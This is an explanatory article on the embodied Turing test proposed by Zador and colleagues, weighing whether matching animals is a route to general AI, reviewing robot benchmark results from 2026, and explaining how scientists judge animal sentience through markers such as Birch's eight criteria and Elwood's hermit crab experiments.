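# The Embodied Turing Test: Would AI Built to Match Animals Be Sentient?

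## What is the embodied Turing test?

The embodied Turing test is a proposed standard for artificial intelligence (AI). An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal it copies. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposed the test as a grand challenge for NeuroAI, the field that uses neuroscience to advance AI and AI models to explain brains. Anthony Zador and Sean Escola are neuroscientists, and their 25 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The paper grew out of discussions after a 2020 conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. It appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and in *Nature Communications* in March 2023.

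Circuits for sensing and moving have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning is a recent addition to them. Zador and colleagues propose the test because they infer from this history that most of the work of building a general intelligence is matching what animals can perceive and do, and that the remaining step to human level would be much smaller. Someone who rejects that inference can still use the test to measure how closely a machine copies an animal.

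### Turing's test of 1950

The name refers to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often as before. In the version researchers usually run today, a judge converses with one human and one machine and has to pick the human.

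Turing confined the game to typing because he wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, and he saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

Turing's forecast took about seventy-five years to come true. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people held five-minute conversations with a human and a program at the same time, then judged which was human. When the experimenters told GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona the figure fell to 36 per cent, according to UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More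 Human Than Real Humans*. Even the lower figure meets Turing's forecast, which required interrogators to be wrong only 30 per cent of the time. Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Zador and colleagues wrote before those results, but they already thought conversation was the wrong thing to test. The language models of 2022 talked well but struggled with cause and effect and physical common sense. A typed exchange also leaves out nearly everything a person shares with a squirrel. They therefore proposed a test that involves a body.

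The group acknowledges that the idea had forerunners. Turing closed his paper by suggesting that one might give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and then teach it English as one teaches a child. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, went further with a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must do everything people can do among real objects and real people, as well as talk. Zador and colleagues added a series of animals to match, and argued that the attempt was now practical because laboratories could record behaviour and brain activity on a large scale and computers could simulate bodies well enough.

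### What counts as passing

The test differs by species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues word the criterion in two ways that are not equivalent. In their paper's abstract, the artificial animal must reach skill levels akin to those of its living counterpart. In the caption to their drawing of the beaver, its behaviour must be indistinguishable from the real animal's, which is what makes this a Turing test. A machine that built a sound dam with a crane arm would meet the first criterion but not the second.

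The proposal doesn't specify a number of judges, a time limit or a pass mark. It replaces the interrogator with recordings of real animals. Biologists compile catalogues of a species' behaviour, called ethograms, and video systems that track an animal's limbs in three dimensions have filled in large parts of them for several laboratory species. Researchers can compare an artificial animal with those records on control of movement, learning over a lifetime, memory, behaviour in unfamiliar situations, or interactions with other animals. The proposal calls for standardising these challenges so that laboratories can compare their progress. An artificial animal is therefore likely to pass some parts of the test before others. An artificial rat could match the gait of real rats perfectly, for example, but be unable to care for a litter of pups.

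Behind the differences between species Zador and colleagues see three traits that animals have in common.

Animals engage with their environments by moving about and acting on things with a purpose. In 2022, robots were far from doing this, even in simulation. The paper suggests that the nervous system could offer design principles. For instance, low-level circuits carry on semi-autonomously when higher ones send no instructions, and a movement that first needs slow planning becomes a fast reflex.

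Animals also behave flexibly. The paper contrasts them with programs that beat people at the video game *Breakout* but fail badly when someone alters the rules slightly or changes a few pixels on the screen. It also gives the example of a self-driving car, which may not know that a crate falling off a truck is dangerous unless its training included such crates, and may treat a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle to avoid at all costs. The authors argue that animals cope better because they have most of the skills they need at birth or learn them from little experience.

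The third trait is that animals compute efficiently. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and would need some 5,700 years to use as much energy. Efficiency is an odd trait to include because nobody can see it by watching behavior. A simulated squirrel that needed a warehouse of processors could still jump exactly like a real one, and it would pass by the stated criterion.

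Zador and colleagues propose a series of tests that runs from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates, roughly following the order of evolution. Almost all animals move towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as threats. Other abilities build on this one, such as combining smell with sight, finding the way back to a place, and weighing a possible meal against a possible predator. Even worms have most of these abilities to some extent, and fish and mammals have more elaborate versions. Each stage would build on the previous one, and biologists' knowledge of each species' body and nervous system would help to define the test and to design an agent that could pass it. Zador and colleagues expect that once a system faithfully copies one species, adapting it to others, perhaps even humans, might be straightforward.

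In 2022 they judged that no AI system was close to passing.

### How researchers build an artificial animal

Most artificial animals so far exist in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move under gravity, friction and contact. Researchers place a model of the animal's body in the simulator, with a skeleton, joints and sometimes muscles. They control the body with an artificial neural network, a large set of simple numerical units whose connections change with training. The network receives readings from the body's sensors and sends commands to the joints.

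Developers usually train the network with reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a formula scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Turing described nearly the same arrangement in 1950, with a reward signal that makes the preceding events more likely to recur and a punishment signal that makes them less likely. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Such a score is a value signal. It marks outcomes as better or worse, but leaves open whether anything feels better or worse.

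Rewarding an agent for success at a task does not by itself produce lifelike movement. An early virtual rat learned to solve its tasks but often moved in ways that no rat would. To fix this, researchers use motion imitation, in which they record real animals and reward the agent according to how closely its movements follow the recording. Roman Vaxenburg, who led the work on a virtual fruit fly at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, compares the trained network to "a little brain" that controls the fly's movements, in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*. In plain imitation, the reward depends only on how closely the movements match, not on why the real animal moved, such as from hunger or fright.

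Some researchers wire their simulated nervous system according to a connectome instead of letting training determine all the connections. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. Zador and colleagues list connectomes and recordings of neural activity among the guides for designing agents that could pass the test.

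Their 2022 verdict needs some updating. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes SCAMPER, a system that trains a virtual rat first to imitate motion and then, through reinforcement learning, to perform tasks such as rearing up and foraging. According to the paper, SCAMPER is the first system to move naturally both when carrying out a trained task and when exploring at random. Part of the evidence is a statistical distance between the joint angles of the virtual rat and those of real ones, so a formula does some of the judging that a human interrogator does in Turing's test. SCAMPER is real progress in reproducing how a rat moves, but it covers only a small part of what a rat does.

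### Behaviour and feeling

Zador and colleagues propose the embodied Turing test as a measure of sensorimotor intelligence. The criterion for passing does not involve experience, and they never claim that the test can detect feelings. They bring up consciousness only to point out how easily a fluent conversation tricks people into attributing it to a chatbot.

But the animals on their list are ones that many people believe, or at least suspect, can suffer. The issue is sentience, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch defines in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) as the capacity for valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad to whoever has it. A creature whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant would not be sentient in this sense, and neither would a machine that sorted outcomes into good and bad without feeling anything. Sentience in Birch's sense does not imply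 high intelligence or a self that persists through time.

Affect is the general term for felt states, including emotions such as fear and enjoyment and the unpleasantness of hunger, thirst or pain. Psychologists commonly place these states along two dimensions, valence (how good or bad the state feels) and arousal (how drowsy or keyed up). Birch argues that valence matters far more ethically than arousal. A drug that turned intense pain into intense pleasure would transform medicine, but one that made the patient sleepy and left the pain just as bad would do little good.

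Pain shows why behaviour may not settle whether an artificial animal is sentient. Birch separates pain from nociception, the detection of actual or potential damage to the body by specialised receptors. The two usually go together in people, but a painkiller may take away the unpleasantness and leave the patient able to tell where the injury is. Suppose an engineer fits an artificial rat with damage sensors and trains it on recordings of injured rats until it limps and guards its paw as they do. The rat then has the right behaviour and something that works like nociception, but we still don't know whether its paw hurts.

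Turing responded to an early form of this worry. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had declared that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt, and that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes rather than merely signal it. Turing answered that, on the strictest reading, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is then true of other people. In practice people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also imagined an oral examination in which a sonnet-writing machine defends its choice of words, and he doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine if its answers were that good. An artificial rat can't be questioned in this way. The judge can only watch how it moves, and its makers trained it to move like a real rat.

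Harnad wanted a body in the test for other reasons and did not think it would solve this problem. He argued that every observation one could make of a candidate fits equally well with its having a mind and with its merely acting as if it had one, so only the candidate could know. He concluded that a robot which behaves just as we do deserves the same benefit of the doubt that we give one another. He did not think the same of simulations, because in his view a simulated mind does not think, just as a simulated aeroplane does not fly. The embodied Turing test does allow simulations, so a simulated beaver that dams a simulated river can pass it. Others hold that sentience needs living tissue, which would rule out robots as well as simulations. Birch doubts that living tissue is necessary. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes also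 requiring a model's internal activity to match the animal's, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

Zador and colleagues do not discuss whether an artificial animal that passed the embodied Turing test would have feelings, and their criterion gives no way to tell. Behaviour is a large part of the evidence that a living rat can suffer. Anyone who accepts that evidence for the rat but rejects it for a machine that behaves identically has to name a difference between them and explain why it bears on feeling.

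## Is matching animals first a good route to general intelligence?

The embodied Turing test is based on an argument about what to build first on the way to human-level machine intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zador and colleagues rest their roadmap on four claims: that abstract thought depends on much older skills, that matching those skills is most of the work of building AGI, that the step from there to human level is small, and that engineers can use neuroscience as a guide.

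Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting all of them. For example, they can agree that running is older than algebra and still doubt that engineers have to build a machine that can run before one that can do algebra.

### The Moravec argument

The idea that abstract thought rests on older skills comes from the AI pioneer Hans Moravec, whom Zador and colleagues quote as saying that abstract thought "is a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Moravec held that it works only because people also have a far older and more powerful knowledge of how to sense and move, most of it unconscious. Zador and colleagues write that the abilities all animals share have a history of more than 500 million years. On those figures, abstract thought has existed for less than a five-thousandth of that time.

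Zador's group also think that the old, basic sensorimotor circuits already contain adaptability, flexibility and the ability to draw general conclusions from a few observations. If so, someone who built a complete artificial mouse would also have built the abilities that AI most obviously lacked in 2022. Programs could beat anyone at chess, but no effective system could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and play, and no machine could build a nest or look after young.

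This account of natural history is plausible, but how long ago an ability evolved does not necessarily show how hard it is to build. Abstract thought may have evolved late only because it did most animals little good. Engineers can also start from an enormous written record of human knowledge, which evolution never had.

Language-model systems have since used that record to solve famous open problems in mathematics, though their developers had not first built a machine that could match a mouse's behavior. Research mathematics is among the most abstract kinds of thinking, so their success is direct evidence against the claim that a machine needs an animal's sensorimotor skills before it can reason abstractly.

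A defender of Moravec can reply that language models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that this text contains much of what those people know about pushing, falling and grasping. That may well be right. But if text carries enough of this knowledge to support research mathematics, engineers can get it without building the animal. The reply therefore preserves Moravec's claim about human thought but abandons his case for matching animals first.

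Another fair objection is that proving theorems is only one part of general intelligence. A system that excels at proofs could still be unable to cook a meal. Evidence about physical skills like these has to come from robots.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots have improved a great deal since 2022, largely through language models. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google took a language model that also handled images and trained it to output a robot's actions directly. Engineers call such systems vision-language-action models.

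On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a new robotics model in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The company had tried it with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the company did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says in 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) that a few weeks of extra training improved the model markedly, and that its performance dropped little when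 it moved to the real line.

This is impressive reliability at one job. But factories make their work predictable, and animals are supposed to have the advantage in unpredictable situations.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version of its painting was very good.

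A more systematic test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled the robot by writing and running code. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model got five practice rounds and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each scene from the same saved files.

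The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Astra played every melody on the toy piano, did every sum on the abacus and fitted every part on the conveyor. Like all the other models, it walked the robot to its goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

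Results from another simulated test platform, RoboColiseum, fit this pattern. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialised controller at general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring. In some tests, the general models relied on help that a rat does not need. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after someone told it to use the handles. When the experimenters removed the written record of past actions, the system picked up a block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

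The gap is closing fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

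Moravec judged rather well which skills would be hard for machines. Machines can prove theorems but can't do the laundry, as one would expect if the skills that evolved earlier were the harder ones. So it looks reasonable to claim that most of the remaining work lies in perception and movement, but not that this work has to come first. If anything, robots have been gaining abilities from models built around language.

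Nobody has measured the step from animal to human intelligence, because nobody has built a complete artificial animal to start from. The step happened quickly in evolution, which is a reason to think it is small, but it could still be hard for engineers, who don't know what changed. Current robot results can't settle this, because a robot that perfectly performed a human chore, such as loading a dishwasher, might still be far from passing for a squirrel.

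### The Animal-AI Testbed

Comparative psychologists, who compare how different species behave, have more relevant tests. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-dimensional computer game in which a program takes the place of the laboratory animal. The first version came out in 2019 with the Animal-AI Testbed, a set of 900 tasks modelled on animal experiments. They cover spatial reasoning, working memory, sense of number and tool use. The organisers at first kept the tasks hidden and used them for a 2020 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics.

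Each task takes place in a square arena 40 units wide, with an agent one unit across. Some objects give rewards, as food would, and others give punishments, as an electric shock would. The experimenter adds walls, ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and so on. The score starts at zero and falls by 1/*T* at every time step, where *T* is the time limit. An agent that collects one object worth *r* at step *k* therefore ends with

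*r* − *k*/*T*

points, and one that wanders about until time runs out ends with −1. The experimenter sets the score that counts as a pass.

One of the environment's experiments tests object permanence, the ability to keep track of something that has gone out of sight. The environment holds the agent still while a green ball that carries a reward drops behind a blue wall. An agent that acts only on what is in view has no reason to go behind the wall. Psychologists have tested infants, several primate species and four parrot species with versions that hide the reward under a cup. They still disagree about how infants and animals solve the problem, so an agent that passes may or may not be solving it the same way.

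Voudouris and colleagues ran several agents on the Testbed and some new tests, and the agents included Dreamer-v3, which they call the state of the art in deep reinforcement learning. People can play the same tasks with a keyboard, so the agents can be compared directly with humans. The paper reports that complex experiments in the environment were still too difficult for the best systems. That assessment predates the language models that now lead the robot rankings. In 2024, researchers were already testing multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, in the environment.

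The Testbed differs from an embodied Turing test because its agent, though it can look like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, is a ball with a few simple actions. A program could pass all 900 tasks without moving like any animal. This makes the Testbed useful for examining the roadmap, because it separates an animal's problem-solving from its control of its limbs. If an artificial rat moved beautifully but never looked behind the wall, its skilled movement would not have brought the flexibility that the Moravec argument leads us to expect. If a language model passed without any training on animals, this kind of flexibility could be achieved without matching animals first.

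### A body for actual intelligence?

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, NeuroAI supporters Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They respond to the success of language models by suggesting that these models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but that a body may be needed for the "actual" kind.

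They call a system embodied if it autonomously senses and acts on its environment in a feedback loop, has a body with physical constraints, and keeps its identity over time. The body may be simulated. They think such a system learns what its own actions do, and so builds an understanding it can use when conditions change.

Their main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also point to the continuity between human behaviour and the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees. The argument from examples is weak by itself, because all the agreed examples are also alive and made of cells, and the same reasoning would make cells necessary for intelligence.

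A better argument for matching animals first is that language models learn during a long and expensive period of training, and their connections then stay fixed while they are in use. Attempts to make them go on learning tend to damage what they learned before, whereas people consolidate new memories every night with little harm to the old ones. This is a serious problem for anybody who wants a machine to learn a job over several months. It's less clear that a body would solve it, since a robot can have fixed connections too, and a program without a body could in principle go on learning from text.

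The evidence that would count against the hypothesis depends on how intelligence is defined. Fellous and colleagues suggest a broad definition: adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex and changing environment. Under that definition, a system with no body isn't intelligent whatever it can do, so no experiment could refute the hypothesis. If intelligence instead means the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems, the hypothesis becomes testable. One could train two similar systems, give only one of them a body for part of the training, and compare them on new problems that need no body. If the disembodied system did just as well across many such problems, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. So would a language model that learned new occupations as people do without ever having a body.

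There is no test of this sort in the workshop report's discussion of general intelligence. Without one, people can call any result "simulated". The word is also odd for mathematics, because a proof found by a program is a real proof, whereas Harnad's simulated aeroplane does not fly.

Even if this argument succeeded, it would not show that AI has to match animals first. An AI agent that works on a computer, sees the results of its actions and corrects itself already meets much of the definition of embodiment, but it lacks a body with physical constraints. A simulated humanoid body would supply one. If that is enough embodiment for AGI, developers don't need to match a beaver or any other animal first.

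The report is more specific about robots, and later results partly support its claims. It argues that language models and vision-language-action models are "not a silver bullet for robotics", because they work in separate turns while a robot has to respond continuously. It also objects that vision-language-action models are tied to particular hardware. This second problem looks less serious now that general models can control an unfamiliar humanoid after five practice rounds. The objection about turns has held up better. In one set of RoboColiseum trials, the complete system took 32.5 minutes, and 58.3 minutes without feedback about errors in its movements, which is longer than most animals could safely spend deliberating.

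### Needed for AGI, or useful anyway

Neuroscience has helped AI before. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual system inspired convolutional networks, the image-recognition programs behind much of modern AI, and studies of animal learning inspired reinforcement learning. But Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance AI takes from neuroscience often rests on findings that are decades old, which they see as a missed opportunity. A sceptic can see the same history as a sign that AI advances well enough without new neuroscience. The route from language models to robots supports the sceptic's view.

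Matching animals is also difficult in practice. By the paper's own account, the greatest challenge is to work out which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI and which ones engineers can ignore. Recordings and wiring maps do not show this by themselves.

The research is still useful to people who build robots. One example involves the reflex that keeps your gaze steady when your head moves. When someone puts on new glasses, the reflex is slightly wrong and the image blurs. Fellous and colleagues explain that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, detects the blur and slowly adjusts the strength of the reflex. A lower circuit then learns the new setting and can switch to it very quickly when the context returns. This combination of slow learning and fast execution is a good design for a robot, and its usefulness doesn't depend on language or AGI.

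The workshop report, however, recommends that engineers borrow principles from animals rather than copy them faithfully, and warns that a neural design may work badly in a body very different from the one it evolved with. Robot builders have little need for behaviour that is indistinguishable from a squirrel's.

Neuroscientists have more use for a close copy. With a good enough artificial rat, they could change a circuit in the model, predict what the same change would do to a living rat, and then check. The Animal-AI researchers have a similar cycle in mind, in which a program's failures lead to new experiments on animals. This reason for building artificial animals holds whether or not they are a good route to AGI, and it favours copies that resemble the animal in their internal workings as well as their behaviour.

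## How do scientists judge whether an animal is sentient?

A rat or a crab can't describe what it feels, so scientists look for traits that are more likely in a sentient animal than in one that feels nothing. They call these traits sentience markers.

Scientists judge whether mammals are sentient mostly by their anatomy. The neocortex, a folded sheet of nerve tissue with six layers, is the part of the human brain most closely linked to experience. Other mammals have one too, and almost all scientists agree that they are sentient. Birds have a structure with similar connections, arranged in clusters instead of layers. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, and the ancestors of crabs and octopuses split from ours more than 500 million years ago.

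A brain with a different layout may still perform the same functions. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* that an octopus's eye is organised very differently from a mammal's, yet nobody concludes that octopuses can't see. So the less an animal's brain resembles ours, the more the case for its sentience has to rest on behaviour.

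### The marker method

Researchers start with people, who can report what they feel, and look for signs that accompany felt pain but not nociception (the detection of harmful stimuli) alone. People in pain nurse the injured place, look for relief, and put up with pain for the sake of something they want. Pulling away from heat is poor evidence of felt pain because a reflex can cause it. When you touch a hot stove, your hand starts to move before you feel pain, and even the severed arm of an octopus pulls back from a pinch.

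Scientists then look for the same traits in an animal, using an experiment whose result a reflex could not explain. *Evaluating animal consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2025), in a passage quoted by York University, states the principle that if conscious experience best explains a behaviour in humans, similar behaviour in another animal can count as evidence of experience in that animal too.

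Finally, researchers ask how many different markers the animal has. Birch compares markers to the symptoms of a disease, since no symptom proves the diagnosis but each one makes it more likely. Bayes' theorem expresses this reasoning exactly. Let *S* mean that the animal is sentient and *M* that it has a certain marker. Then

P(*S* | *M*) / P(not *S* | *M*) = [P(*S*) / P(not *S*)] × [P(*M* | *S*) / P(*M* | not *S*)]

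Learning that the animal has the marker multiplies the odds that it is sentient by the last fraction, which measures how strongly the marker supports sentience. For damage receptors, this fraction can't be much above 1, because an animal without feelings would also benefit from detecting damage.

Finding several good markers in an animal multiplies the odds of sentience once for each marker, but only if the markers are independent of one another. Nicola Clayton, the Cambridge psychologist who wrote the foreword to the 2021 review, wonders whether some markers tend to occur together, such as the two that involve painkillers. If they do, finding both is weaker evidence of sentience than finding two independent markers.

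### The eight criteria

The British government commissioned the review while it was preparing a law on animal sentience. Birch's team at the London School of Economics read more than 300 studies of cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps). They started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some were too narrow. One required receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, although other animals might regulate pain with different chemicals. Others were too easy to satisfy because a reflex could meet them.

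The team's revised list concentrates on pain:

1. The animal has nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli (anatomical).
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses (anatomical).
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions (anatomical).
4. Chemicals change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they eased or worsened a feeling. They may be the animal's own neurotransmitters or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines (pharmacological).
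5. It makes motivational trade-offs, weighing a threat or injury against a possible reward (behavioural).
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by guarding or rubbing the particular place that is hurt (behavioural).
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm (behavioural).
8. When injured, it values a painkiller: it learns to take the drug, prefers places where the drug is available, or puts the drug ahead of other needs such as food (behavioural, though the test uses a drug).

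The team later tightened the criterion on learning to exclude the simplest kind, in which two stimuli arrive together and the animal comes to respond to one as it did to the other. Rats' spinal cords can learn this way when disconnected from the brain, and people can learn this way from images shown too briefly to see.

Birch and colleagues consider the last criterion particularly compelling. The biologist Robyn Crook, Birch writes, tested it on pygmy octopuses. Octopuses injected with acetic acid came to avoid the chamber where they had received the injection, even if they had preferred it before. They also scraped at the injection site. A local anaesthetic stopped the scraping, and the octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. Octopuses injected only with salt water did not change their preferences. Each group had only seven or eight animals, but it is hard to see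 how a reflex could make an octopus return to the place where it got relief.

The team counted how many of the eight criteria an animal met with high or very high confidence. Meeting seven or eight counts as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence, and two as some evidence. If an animal meets fewer than two, its sentience is unknown or unlikely. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, octopuses met seven, and jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. A low score often means only that nobody has looked for the evidence, and the team was not confident that any group it reviewed failed a criterion.

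### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty sea snail shells, which they depend on for protection. The common European species prefers the shells of flat periwinkles to those of grey top shells. Robert Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, used this preference to test whether a crab's response to an electric shock is a reflex or a decision. A reflex should be the same in either kind of shell, but a crab that weighs the shock against the value of its shell should tolerate more shock to keep a shell it prefers.

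In the first experiment, Elwood and his colleague Appel fitted both kinds of shell with wires that delivered shocks to the crab's abdomen. They began at a low voltage and gave a stronger shock every two seconds. According to Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the kind of shell didn't affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, but they abandoned top shells at a lower average voltage (15.0 volts) than periwinkle shells (17.7 volts).

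This is what we would expect if flinching is a reflex and leaving is a decision. But the statistical evidence is weak. If the shell made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would turn up by chance 4.65 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent limit. Birch and colleagues note that the more common test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would double the figure to 9.3 per cent, which researchers would not normally call significant.

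Elwood and Appel then tried ten shocks at a constant 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Eight of the 22 crabs in top shells left them (36 per cent), compared with four of the 33 in periwinkle shells (12 per cent). The difference was again only just significant.

The two kinds of shell also differ in shape, and Elwood later suggested that the wires may have touched the crab more closely in top shells and so shocked it harder. The flinching is some evidence against this, because a harder shock should also have made crabs in top shells flinch at a lower voltage, but they didn't.

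A third experiment avoided the problem by varying the smell of the water instead of the shell. The shock rose by one volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the shock reached 25 volts. With no added smell, 95 per cent of the crabs left. With the smell of a shore crab, a predator, only 41 per cent did. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, takes this as a trade-off between escaping the shocks and avoiding the predator. Birch and colleagues were less convinced, because a strong smell of mussels, a possible food, also kept crabs in their shells. They had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs in the required sense.

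More recent work on shore crabs strengthens the case. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, put crabs in a lit arena with a dark shelter and shocked some of them inside the shelter. Crabs dislike light and normally go into the dark. After repeated trials, they were more likely to go in if the light was bright and the shock had been weak. They were deciding from memory, since no shock was present to set off a reflex. Even a day after being shocked, hermit crabs inspected a new shell less thoroughly before moving in, as if they valued the old one less.

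Even a real trade-off may have a simple cause. A hungry nematode worm tolerates more danger than a well-fed one, apparently because hunger makes it less able to detect threats. That isn't enough to meet the criterion, which requires the animal to compare different needs on a common scale. Elwood concludes that the crabs' behaviour is consistent with pain but does not prove it.

### Acting without proof

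Inconclusive evidence of sentience can still be a reason to take care. Birch calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence "implies a realistic possibility of sentience" that "it would be irresponsible to ignore" when making policy that affects the system. The evidence must also be "rich enough to allow the identification of welfare risks" and to let people design and assess precautions. A candidate need not be sentient, or even probably sentient. Calling something a candidate is partly a value judgement, since it depends on what a responsible person may ignore.

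An *investigation priority* is a system that "falls short of the requirements for sentience candidature" but could plausibly meet them after further research. Human activity must also affect it in ways that might call for precautions if it were a candidate. Birch classes most decapods as sentience candidates, but he classes the group that includes the most heavily farmed shrimps as an investigation priority because hardly anyone has studied those shrimps for signs of sentience.

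New York University's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a public statement from April 2024, uses similar language. It says there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds. It also says the evidence points to at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects. It calls it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal. The declaration covers any conscious experience, including sights and sounds, and not only feelings that are good or bad.

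Birch helped to organise the declaration, and 536 scientists and philosophers had signed it by January 2025. Some researchers objected, and a commentary in The Transmitter called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The claim about invertebrates is fairly modest, though, because a realistic possibility can still be unlikely.

### Bodily needs, moods and learning

Birch worries that the eight criteria focus too much on pain. The team had practical reasons for this focus: welfare law is mostly about suffering, and most of the experiments had looked for pain. But an animal might feel other things without feeling pain. Three broader kinds of condition are useful for thinking about artificial animals.

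Homeostatic conditions concern bodily needs, such as keeping energy and temperature within safe limits. Birch considers homeostasis relevant only when a disturbance in the body changes how the animal values its options, as when a hungry goldfish risks a stronger electric shock to reach food. He does not count homeostasis by itself as a marker, because every living thing regulates itself, whether or not it feels anything.

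Affective conditions concern mood-like states that influence many decisions. Crayfish that have received shocks avoid the brightly lit arms of a maze, but explore them again when given a human anti-anxiety drug. Experimenters also test for something like pessimism. They teach an animal that green means a reward and blue a punishment, then show it a colour in between to see whether it reacts as if expecting punishment. Bees and fruit flies have shown this bias in versions of the test.

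Associative-learning conditions concern what an animal can learn to connect. In trace conditioning, for example, a person hears a tone and feels a puff of air on the eye about a second later. To blink at the right moment, the person must learn to link the two events despite the delay. Some evidence suggests that people do this better when they are conscious that the tone predicts the puff. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a much more open-ended kind of learning as a marker of minimal consciousness.

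### Objections and replies

Scientists on all sides agree that no single marker is decisive. Sceptics also doubt that more behavioural evidence would help. Their best evidence is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in some or all of their visual field. One patient who said he was blind across the whole field still walked down a long corridor and steered around the obstacles. If he could do that without visual experience, a crab might be able to make all its decisions without any experience.

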